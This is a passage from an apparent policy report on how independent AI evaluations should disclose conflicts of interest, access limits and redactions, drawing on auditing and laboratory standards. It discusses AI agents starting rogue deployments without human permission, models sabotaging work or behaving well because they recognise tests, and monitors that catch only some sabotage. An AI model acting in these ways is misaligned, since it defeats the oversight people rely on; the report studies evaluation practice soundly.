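- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to GPT-4o's system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The first example is partly to METR's credit. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of process disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered what the question failed to cover. His point is that the question allowed METR to answer "No" accurately despite those talks. The other two examples show that the checklist can miss a recent tie, but not that the tie affected the work. METR could have kept Cunningham away from the parts about OpenAI, and it would be useful to disclose whether it did.

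Bak-Coleman's second concern is competitors. AEF-1 forbids the developer to control the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to do so, although the evaluator would have to disclose the competitor's stake. According to Bak-Coleman, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. He acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they let a panel member with a tie to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

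Limited time or access rarely gives readers a reason to doubt a problem that an evaluator reports, but a tie to one of the developer's competitors does. An evaluator that a competitor partly owned would have a motive to find problems, so readers should look for a reproducible example before believing a damaging result from it.

The third objection is about family and friends. AEF-1 covers shares that a spouse or dependant holds, but the sister in the parable is neither. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. Evaluators could state in their report whether anyone on the team had a close personal relationship with someone whose work they assessed. Listing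 every friendship would be intrusive and probably useless.

Bak-Coleman's last two objections are that AEF-1 can't address the influence of future access and that evaluators' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The first is a limit of disclosure in general, because no checklist could remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The second is a gap that evaluators could begin to close by asking their largest donors whether they hold such stakes.

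AEF-1 offers some protection against these problems. It has a general rule that evaluators disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which an honest evaluator could read as covering a job offer or a sister's shares. It also requires each evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which can go further than the checklist. Transluce's policy, for example, is to report donations from competitors' employees alongside its results. METR's is for staff to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the description would trust the assessment materially less.

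METR's test is demanding, but METR applies it to itself. Transluce's policy has no look-back period, so it wouldn't necessarily have covered Hewitt's consulting. General duties also leave the decision to the person with the conflict, who is badly placed to judge it. Specific questions don't rely on that judgment. The Forum could fix the first loophole by asking about the previous three years and any talks about future work.

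### What medical journals require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose disclosure form many journals use, asks authors to disclose relationships from the past 36 months, the usual period in medicine. Support for the work itself has no time limit. The form covers any organisation whose interests the article might affect, so it includes competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* uses a 48-month period. Either period would almost certainly have covered Cunningham's time at OpenAI, since the move to METR was public by September 2025 and the *Frontier Risk Report* appeared in May 2026.

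Medical editors adopted disclosure rules after long experience with industry money. In a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results for the product 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Standard checks on the studies' methods couldn't explain the difference, so a careful reader of the methods section would often have missed it.

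A gap of that size could halve the number of unfavourable reports. Suppose independent evaluators would reach favourable conclusions about 60 of 100 AI models. If sponsored evaluators did so 34% more often, they would reach favourable conclusions about roughly 80, leaving 20 unfavourable reports instead of 40.

Some of the gap in medicine may have innocent causes, such as companies choosing to test their most promising products. The figures also come from a field where the sponsor often designs the study, while Transluce and METR choose many of their own questions. The medical figures are a good reason to disclose funding, but readers can't use them to work out how far to discount a particular AI evaluation.

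### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether people can make that kind of discount. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a figure to each of them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

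Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when participants didn't know about the conflict and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel a warning gives them permission to exaggerate.

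An AI evaluator risks its reputation more than a participant in a one-off experiment does, because it publishes under its own name and other researchers may later test the same model and expose the evaluator's mistakes. But readers of a private assessment are much like the participants who saw the jar from across the room. They can't inspect the evidence, so they have to guess how much to discount the evaluator's conclusions. If they learn that 32% of its income came from a competitor's employees, they still don't know whether to adjust those conclusions, or by how much. Disclosure is more useful when the evaluator also reports what it did about the conflict, such as having someone without the tie repeat the analysis.

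### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

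If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, METR's 28 person-weeks at Anthropic would have cost about $215,000, so $10 million would pay for more than 40 such projects, not counting computing power. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money. Rotating evaluators would make the shortage worse, since each new team would have to learn the company's systems. The fund would also need protection from its contributors, because Koivula and Tlaie want the industry's Frontier Model Forum to start it, and companies that could stop paying at any time would still have influence over it.

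The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from companies that opted in, and assign an evaluator to each audit. Assigning evaluators would directly address their incentive to please a company in order to be hired again. If the clearinghouse chose at random among five accredited evaluators, each would have a one-in-five chance of getting the next job, regardless of what it wrote about the last model.

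The proposal has two weak points. Companies would join by choice, so one that disliked its assigned evaluators could leave. The clearinghouse would also answer to the government, and the proposal itself warns of growing partisan influence over federal agencies. Evaluators might then worry about pleasing officials instead of developers.

Neither plan would change where evaluators used to work or whom they know. If most accredited evaluators shared the same few donors, assigning them at random wouldn't make them more independent of those donors. Under both plans, the developer would still control its models and records unless a law required it to open them. Even under Illinois's coming audit law, the developer will commission its own auditor. Letting someone else choose the auditor would remove much of the incentive to please the company.

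## How auditors and testing laboratories report limits on their work

Financial auditors depend on the companies they audit for fees and evidence, much as AI evaluators depend on developers for access. But if an auditor can't get enough evidence, professional rules determine which kind of opinion they may give, and regulators may then reject the company's accounts. An AI evaluator that can't get enough evidence mostly decides for itself how much that matters, and the developer can usually release the model whatever the evaluator decides.

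### How an auditor decides

An auditor gives an opinion on a company's financial statements as a whole. A clean opinion means the auditor has enough evidence to conclude that the statements contain no material misstatement, roughly an error large enough to affect readers' decisions. Auditors in many countries follow the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, or ISA 705, covers cases where the auditor can't give a clean opinion. An auditor who is missing evidence has to answer four questions:

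1. Is there another way to get the evidence? An auditor who missed the annual stock count may be able to count the stock later and work backwards from the sales records. If that provides enough evidence, there is no scope limitation, the auditing term for being unable to obtain evidence that the audit needed.
2. Did the company's management impose the limit? If so, and the limit is likely to prevent a clean opinion, the auditor must ask management to lift it. If management refuses, the auditor normally has to tell the board and look for alternatives.
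3. Could the gap conceal a material error? If not, the auditor can still give a clean opinion.
4. Could the effects also be pervasive? They are if they aren't confined to particular items, if they could affect a substantial proportion of the statements, or if they concern disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding.

The last two answers determine the opinion.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
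|---|---|---|
| The auditor has found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a company reports assets of $100 million, and the auditor can't examine a foreign investment recorded at $6 million. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for the possible effects of that investment. If the company had no reliable records for $60 million of stock, the auditor would probably disclaim, which means stating that they express no opinion on the accounts. If management caused a gap that large, the auditor must withdraw from the audit if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim.

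The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US-listed companies. Its *AS 3105* (2017) uses the same kinds of opinion but is stricter about limits that the client imposes. If these limits are significant, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

AS 3105 also requires a qualified opinion to make an exception for whatever might be wrong with the accounts because of a limit on the audit, so that readers know which figures to distrust. An exception only for "the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit" is not enough. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule, which would stop them from writing only "we could not read the chain of thought" without saying which findings might be wrong as a result. The auditor must also explain the limits in their own report and not leave this to the company's notes. A similar rule would stop AI evaluators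 from leaving the explanation to the developer's system card.

### What a limited audit costs a listed company

*Accountants' reports and attestation reports*, a rule from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires auditors to name any procedure they considered necessary but left out, and to explain why. Disclosing the omission doesn't excuse it. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), if an auditor qualifies an opinion because of limited scope, SEC staff conclude that the required audit hasn't taken place. A disclaimer of opinion doesn't meet the requirement either. The staff then treat the company's filing as late, which can stop the company from using a simpler form to sell new securities. Companies can request a waiver in advance, but the staff accept qualified reports only in rare cases.

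A listed company therefore has a strong reason to give its auditor the evidence. The same incentive could work for AI developers. Suppose a bad report would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a serious problem, and an evaluator with full access would find the problem 90% of the time. Giving full access has an expected cost of $18 million. The developer will be tempted to limit the evaluation if doing so costs nothing, but it will do better to open its records if a limited evaluation costs it $30 million. A developer that already knows about the problem would still refuse, because it would expect to lose $90 million by opening its records, but everyone else would then take the refusal as a warning.

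### Government auditors and confidential information

US government auditors often examine programmes whose details they can't publish. They follow *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes it. Of the audits the Yellow Book covers, performance audits, which assess how well a programme works, are the most similar to AI evaluation.

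Performance auditors must report any significant constraint on their work, including denied or excessively delayed access to records or people. If they leave out confidential or sensitive information, they must disclose the omission and explain why it was necessary. They must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and change the wording if the report might otherwise mislead readers. They can put the omitted details in a separate report for people authorised to read them.

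Suppose auditors try 20 attacks on an agency's network. The agency blocks 19, but the last one gives the auditors control of the whole system. The auditors may have good security reasons not to publish how that attack worked. But if they reported only the 19 blocked attacks, readers would think the network was safe, so the public report would also have to say that a serious weakness remained.

Under its redaction policy, METR has the right to disclose whether its findings depend on redacted information. Auditors who follow the Yellow Book, the US government's auditing standards, have a duty to prevent omissions from misleading readers, so they can't sign that duty away in a contract. The audited agency can comment on the draft, but the auditors can publish without its comments if they don't arrive within a reasonable time. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from delaying a report by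 failing to reply.

Unlike government auditors, who have to justify what they leave out, AI evaluators often have to justify what they include. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that evaluators like METR have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. An evaluator who runs out of time to justify each item will tend to publish too little.

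### What a laboratory's report must state

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, deals mainly with what a laboratory tested and how. Most of its reporting rules have a close equivalent in AI evaluation.

| What the laboratory must report | Equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The item tested and, where necessary, its condition | The checkpoint, and which safeguards were on |
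| The date of the test and, where it matters, the date the item arrived | The dates of testing, and when the evaluator received the model |
| The method, with any additions, deviations or exclusions | The testing software, and any planned tests that the evaluator changed or dropped |
| Conditions needed to interpret the results | The interface, reasoning effort and token limits |
| Which information came from the customer | What the developer said about training or later changes |
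| That the results relate only to the items tested | That the results may not hold for later versions |

The standard also covers samples that arrive in poor condition. Suppose a laboratory needs a water sample to stay cold, but the bottle arrives warm. If the customer still wants the test, the laboratory can go ahead, but its report must state which results the warmth may have affected. Warmth could make the bacteria count badly wrong without changing the lead measurement. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose connection cut off long answers should say which scores this may have lowered, because a general warning would cast doubt on all of them.

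Laboratories must also distinguish their opinions from their results, and state the measurement uncertainty where it affects how readers should interpret a result. ISO/IEC 17025 is a good model for describing a test, but it does little to prevent selective publication, because the report normally goes to the customer, who may never publish it.

### An invented AI evaluation under audit rules

Suppose an evaluator spends six weeks at an AI developer. The evaluator can query the released model and several internal ones, with and without safeguards. It can also fine-tune the released model and search the company's logs. But it can't read any model's chain of thought, and its contract bars it from publishing results about the internal models. The developer wants the evaluator's opinion on five claims.

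| The developer's claim | What the evaluator could examine | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| A skilled team can't get past the released model's safeguards in six weeks | Six weeks of attempts through the public service, all unsuccessful | Clean |
| The released model lacks the skill for long network attacks | It failed all 40 tests; fine-tuning ruled out deliberate failure on 36 | Qualified |
| The released model has no tendency to undermine human control | Its behaviour in tests, but not whether it recognised them as tests | Disclaimer |
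| The released model never attempted this while staff used it last year | Three months of logs, because time ran out | Disclaimer |
| The company's monitors catch at least 80% of sabotage attempts by any of its models | They caught 45 of 50 attempts by the released model and 20 of 50 by an internal one | Adverse, but the contract bars publication |

The evaluator can give a clean opinion on the first claim because it doesn't need the model's reasoning to determine whether the safeguards stopped the attacks.

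For the second claim, the evaluator got most of the missing evidence another way, by training the model to perform the attacks as well as it could. The model still failed 36 of the 40. Under the PCAOB's rule on wording, the opinion could read: "The model lacks the skill for these attacks, except for the possible effects of deliberate failure on four of them." But if those four included an attack on a power grid, they could matter more than the other 36, and the evaluator should then disclaim an opinion. An auditor can measure in money how much of the accounts a gap affects, but an evaluator has to judge whether the missing evidence could reverse the conclusion.

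The evaluator has no good substitute for the reasoning when assessing the third claim, one of four listed by Apollo Research, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The evaluator would also attach a disclaimer to another claim on the list, that the company would detect subversive reasoning.

With more time, the evaluator might be able to give an opinion on the fourth claim. The developer could also narrow the claim to the three months the evaluator searched. Even then, the evaluator could probably give only a qualified opinion, because without the reasoning it might mistake sabotage for an honest error.

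The fifth claim doesn't fit the audit procedure. The evaluator has evidence that the claim is false, but the contract bars it from publishing that evidence, and publishing only the released model's 90% would mislead readers. Before testing begins, the evaluator should either refuse the publication ban or insist that the claim cover only released models, so that readers can't infer a bad result from the change.

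If the developer had promised access to the chain of thought and then withdrawn it in the second week, an evaluator following ISA 705 would have to object, raise the problem with the board and look for other ways to do the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends clear procedures for escalating such problems. An evaluator that still can't do the work may have to withdraw. A US-listed company must publicly announce its auditor's resignation, but an AI evaluator bound by a secrecy agreement might leave without outsiders knowing it had been there.

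Another auditing rule would have applied if the developer had refused access from the start. Under ISA 210, a companion standard, auditors may not accept an audit if they already expect its terms to force a disclaimer, unless the law requires them to accept it. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would exclude many evaluations that are still worth doing. It should instead apply to each claim separately, so that the evaluator could accept the work on the safeguards but refuse to endorse a claim it can't test.

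The audit rules also need changing for reports that cover several claims. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers might pay more attention to the good news. If the invented evaluator had to give one opinion on the model's overall safety, it would disclaim, and this rule would then waste good evidence by preventing a clean opinion on the safeguards. The evaluator should instead give an opinion on each claim and no overall verdict, and the contract should bar the developer from quoting the clean opinion without the others.

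### Whether AI evaluation is ready for verdicts

A short audit opinion is useful because accounting rules define what the auditor checked. AI evaluators have no comparable rules for judging whether a developer might lose control of a model. Cotra calls the science of this risk "nascent" and argues that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks evaluators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing the evidence.

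Cotra wants this evidence to help companies and outside scientists develop shared safety standards. Researchers at AI companies already read rivals' reports to learn how those rivals train and monitor models, but the reports seldom give enough detail to copy the methods. Sharing that detail privately has proved very difficult. Publishing it would also involve scientists who gain less than company employees from faster AI development and might prefer a different balance between speed and safety.

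METR published an appendix on the methods it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can still interpret the report about as well as Cotra can.

Apollo Research is more willing to borrow from auditing. It proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, and says that many of its principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Its four claims partly address Cotra's complaint that companies rarely make claims an outsider could verify, because an outsider can investigate them once a developer adopts them. For example, one confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that the model never attempted it during internal use.

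Audit-style verdicts suit some claims better than others. If a developer claims that its monitor was running for every internal use in September, two competent evaluators with the logs should reach the same answer, and readers lose little by seeing only that answer. But if the developer claims that a model has no tendency towards subversion, the same two could disagree about which tests count and how much a clean result proves. Readers then need to see the evidence, as Cotra argues.

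The types of audit opinion also can't show readers how much evidence an evaluator saw but couldn't publish. METR saw such evidence in its November assessment of Anthropic. An auditor who has seen enough evidence can give a clean opinion without publishing any of it. Investors accept this partly because auditors need a licence, regulators inspect their work, and investors can sue them. AI evaluators mostly lack these safeguards, so their reports need to distinguish evidence the evaluator couldn't see from evidence it saw but couldn't publish.

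PCAOB rules also distinguish uncertainty about the future from evidence that management withholds. If nobody can yet know how a lawsuit will end, the auditor can still give a clean opinion, as long as the available evidence supports what the company says about it. If management withholds existing evidence about the lawsuit, the auditor has a scope limitation. AI evaluators should similarly separate what nobody knows how to measure from what the developer wouldn't show them. More research might solve the first problem, but the second remains unless the developer grants access or a law requires it.

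### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Andersen gave clean opinions on Enron's accounts for 1997 to 2000, though it could have given a qualified or adverse opinion or disclaimed an opinion. In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for those years by nearly $600 million and filed for bankruptcy the following month.

Andersen had staff working permanently in Enron's offices, so poor access doesn't explain the failure. Andersen also had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, which paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

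The harsh consequences of a bad opinion may have made this pressure on auditors worse. A company that can't file its accounts without a clean opinion has a strong reason to press its auditor for one. If a disclaimer could delay the release of an AI model, developers would press evaluators in the same way. If disclaimers carry fixed consequences, evaluators' independence therefore needs strong protection.

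In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The SEC asks whether a relationship gives the auditor a shared or conflicting interest with the client, has them check their own work, or makes them act as the client's manager, employee, or advocate.

AI evaluators could answer the same questions in their reports. Goodfire, for example, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training, and would fail the second test if it later gave an independent opinion on a monitoring system it had helped build. Evaluators with employee-like access would fail the third test if they made safety decisions for the company, but not just because they can read what employees read. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out evaluators that the developer owns or governs. It doesn't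 expressly forbid evaluators to assess systems they helped build, so a report should disclose any such work.

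## Reporting standards for AI evaluations and how far reports meet them

AI evaluators have a few recent reporting standards, all voluntary. AEF-1 covers the terms on which an outside evaluator worked. STREAM, a 2025 standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, covers how a report describes a test and its results. Leaderboards, system cards, benchmark papers and company blogs still present results in incompatible formats, often without the details readers need to interpret them.

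### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is about 19 pages long, including the checklist. The author list given in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) begins with Conrad Stosz of Transluce and includes Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what AEF-1 says a credible evaluation needs:

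- enough technical access, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore, and to change a test and run it again
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results

The evaluator must also be able to state that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control" over it (quoted in Bak-Coleman). For most other ties, such as a competitor's shareholding or a staff member who also works for the developer, disclosure is enough.

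AEF-1's minimum for access is low, since anyone with a paid account can send a released model open-ended queries. A null result from such queries may be very weak evidence. Evaluators also judge for themselves whether they had "enough" time and computing power. Someone who questioned a model with safeguards for three days and someone who spent 11 weeks with a model without them could both sincerely say they had enough. A report that claims to meet AEF-1 should therefore state the actual access and hours beside each checklist answer.

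AEF-1 may be more useful before an evaluation than after it. If a client wants to choose the test methods, the evaluator can reply that the work would then fail a published standard, which is easier than arguing from scratch. Official support also helps, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. The endorsement doesn't bind anyone, but it could make the EU code's vague rule on "adequate" access more specific.

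In its September letter, the AI Evaluator Forum pointed to early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three helped found the Forum and have staff who helped write the standard. SecureBio now applies principles that expand on AEF-1 to every model assessment it conducts. Adoption by an evaluator that had no part in writing the standard would be more impressive, as would a report in which one of the three admitted failing a condition.

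### METR's Frontier Risk Report as an example

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was one of the first reports to include a completed AEF-1 checklist. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

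METR states that its assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The dates matter because METR expected the possible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The reassuring half of its conclusion was about nine weeks old when the report came out, and it is weak evidence about the models of December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

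Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. This describes the access much better than "pre-release access" would. But unless the evaluator can check a full list of internal models, it relies on the company's own account of which ones are "most capable".

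METR didn't have the same evidence about every company. For Anthropic, it drew on a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attack on a system to find its weaknesses, which an Anthropic employee had initiated separately from the project. METR hoped to arrange similar exercises at other companies. A weakness could therefore appear only in the evidence on Anthropic because METR looked harder there. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is a poor basis for ranking them.

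METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, under which METR had needed the companies' approval to publish.

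According to the report's redaction summary, none of the redactions made without a note were important to METR's conclusions. A footnote explains that companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and that METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out several interesting supporting details without a note.

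Small omissions can add up. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious problem, and a company removes ten independent details, each of which would raise the odds of the problem by a fifth. No single detail would seem important, but together they would raise the reader's estimate to about 61%. METR's statement can be read as covering the omissions as a whole, and METR may well have meant that, but it would be better to say so explicitly.

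In the same footnote, METR is unusually frank about how its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but it biases a report if the evaluator is stricter with criticism than with praise. METR doesn't say whether it applied the same test to flattering claims.

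These admissions help readers weigh METR's findings. Pressure to stay on good terms would tend to make METR play down a risk, so its finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment is, if anything, more credible. Its finding that they couldn't make one highly robust deserves more doubt.

Readers still can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR had promised that any company could leave silently, and there are so few leading developers that even publishing the number of departures might reveal which company left. The executive summary doesn't give staff hours or token budgets, which would help readers judge the reassuring half of the conclusion. The public can't compare the report with the private versions. As Bak-Coleman pointed out, the checklist omits one contributor's recent job at OpenAI.

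### How STREAM scores a report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed the criteria with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version is for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't fully cover red-teaming or studies of "uplift", which is how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already have.

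| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which results would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability |
| Construction and scoring of the test | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the techniques used |
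| The model's performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Comparison with people | 5 | Who the people were and how well they did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | How long anyone had to interpret the results before release |

A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. For example, if a developer used 48 questions from a longer test and stated only that number, the report would get half a point. For a full point, it would also have to give the length of the original test and explain how the developer chose the 48. The choice could matter a lot, since using the easiest questions would make the model look more dangerous and using the hardest would make it look safer.

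The criterion on what a test can rule out comes closest to asking for a detection probability. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which novices score 60%. The test is probably easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% very likely lacks expert skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed. For full credit, the report must also state whether the evaluator set the threshold before running the test. Otherwise, an evaluator who saw a score of 63% could then decide that only 70% was worrying.

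The three elicitation criteria cover much of what a reader needs to interpret a low score. If a report describes the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques in enough detail, the reader can begin to tell whether the model was unable to answer the questions or refused to. McCaslin and colleagues note that many existing reports leave this unclear.

The criterion on interpretation time is less common and very useful, because readers can tell from the number of days whether evaluators got their results too late to investigate an odd score. Another criterion in the same group covers notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a developer gave everyone three weeks but overruled a biologist who thought the model was dangerous, the disagreement would be far more informative than the number of days.

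STREAM's points don't reflect how much each omission matters. For a model-graded test with a human comparison, 23 of the criteria apply. A report that left out the version and the safeguards could still satisfy 21 of them, or 91%, even though either omission could make a null result impossible to interpret. It helps to check which points a report lost before looking at the total.

A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it confirms that it shared them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party makes a statement about them. This is much better than an ordinary redaction because someone outside the company has seen the missing material. The party should also state whether the material changes the conclusion.

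McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM mainly for developers' own model reports, though they want outside evaluators to fill in the parts those evaluators know best. STREAM's summary checklist has no item on who could change or block a result, who paid for the work, or what access the developer refused. A developer could therefore get full marks for reporting an outside test without disclosing that it could have blocked the results.

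### Audit Cards and the governments' guidance

*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal by Staufer and colleagues, covers more of the evaluator's circumstances. They surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation and produced a template for six kinds of context: the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, its methods, access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. The template also asks for justifications, limitations and assumptions throughout. A developer can include all this in its system card instead of a separate document, but the evaluator should then approve the wording, since the developer may describe the restrictions it placed on the evaluator favorably.

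Governments have concentrated on test methods. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego for people from industry and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government testing bodies. The meeting produced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency. The network's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs and drafting reports in advance. It covers only automated evaluations, so it has little bearing on evaluators who interview staff or review a company's safety case.

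The network's members published companion articles, including one by the Canadian institute on what evaluators should share. AISI describes it as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for hazardous details, methods of bypassing safeguards, and test material that would lose its value if models trained on it. The AAIMES Network article gives four purposes for disclosure: helping readers interpret results accurately, use them in deployment decisions, judge the evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

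Of these four purposes, repeating an evaluation requires by far the most disclosure, because another evaluator would need the questions and probably the code. An evaluator with good reasons to keep its questions secret can still serve the other three purposes by disclosing the model version, access, effort and terms, so the need to protect the questions is a poor reason to withhold those details.

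The EU may eventually formalize some of this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about how qualified and independent such evaluators should be.

### The standards compared

| Condition | AEF-1 | STREAM | Audit Cards | NAAIMES guidance and companion articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Transparent methods | Exact version and active safeguards | Scope of the evaluation | — |
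| Access | At least open-ended queries, ideally internals | No separate item | Access to resources | — |
| Time and effort | Enough computing power and time | Elicitation, number of runs, time for interpretation | Methods and access to resources | Advance preparation, reading transcripts, setting priorities |
| Publication rights | Evaluator controls how it presents results | No item | Integrity of the process and review, in general terms | — |
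| Redactions | — | An independent party comments on hazardous details left out | — | Some sensitive details may stay private |
| Conflicts of interest | No control by the developer; disclosure of other ties | No item | Auditor's identity | — |

Reporting standards cover publication rights and redactions least. This makes sense for STREAM, because readers know that a developer can edit its own model report. The gap is serious when the report includes an outsider's findings, because readers may assume that the outsider approved the summary and could have published a different one.

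AEF-1's condition on presentation helps, but an evaluator can control every sentence it publishes and still have to leave out its best evidence, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic showed. The Forum's later letter, which sets a time limit on redactions, goes further than the standards in the table.

Another weak point is the reporting of refused requests. A developer can give an evaluator enough access to meet a minimum standard and still refuse to share the one set of logs needed to test the developer's main claim. Transluce has promised to publish each request and OpenAI's answer, which would give readers more information than a statement that its access was sufficient.

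An outside evaluator could cover most of the table by using AEF-1 to report its working conditions and STREAM to report its tests. METR staff contributed to both, according to METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025), so the two should fit together fairly easily. The evaluator would mainly need to add a list of refused requests and a statement on whether the redactions, taken together, affect its conclusions.

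### What surveys of published reports have found

Surveys of AI companies' reports mostly find large gaps. McCaslin and colleagues cite several earlier reviews in which researchers found that model reports often omitted basic details of method. Some reports claimed that a model scored above the human average without defining which humans. Others gave no human comparison even where one was clearly relevant. Some developers changed the published tests they used. OpenAI, for example, turned the multiple-choice questions of a biology benchmark into open-ended ones for its o3 report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare the score with earlier results unless they knew exactly what had changed.

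McCaslin and colleagues scored several existing model reports while developing STREAM to test whether the standard's wording was clear, not to rank the companies.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously, but they couldn't make up for everything the developers left out, because only a developer can authoritatively report its training data sources or computing infrastructure. Developers interviewed for the study often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

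*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new questions and included some companies for the first time. The index also covers much more than evaluation, so a company could score well overall and still disclose little about how outsiders tested its model.

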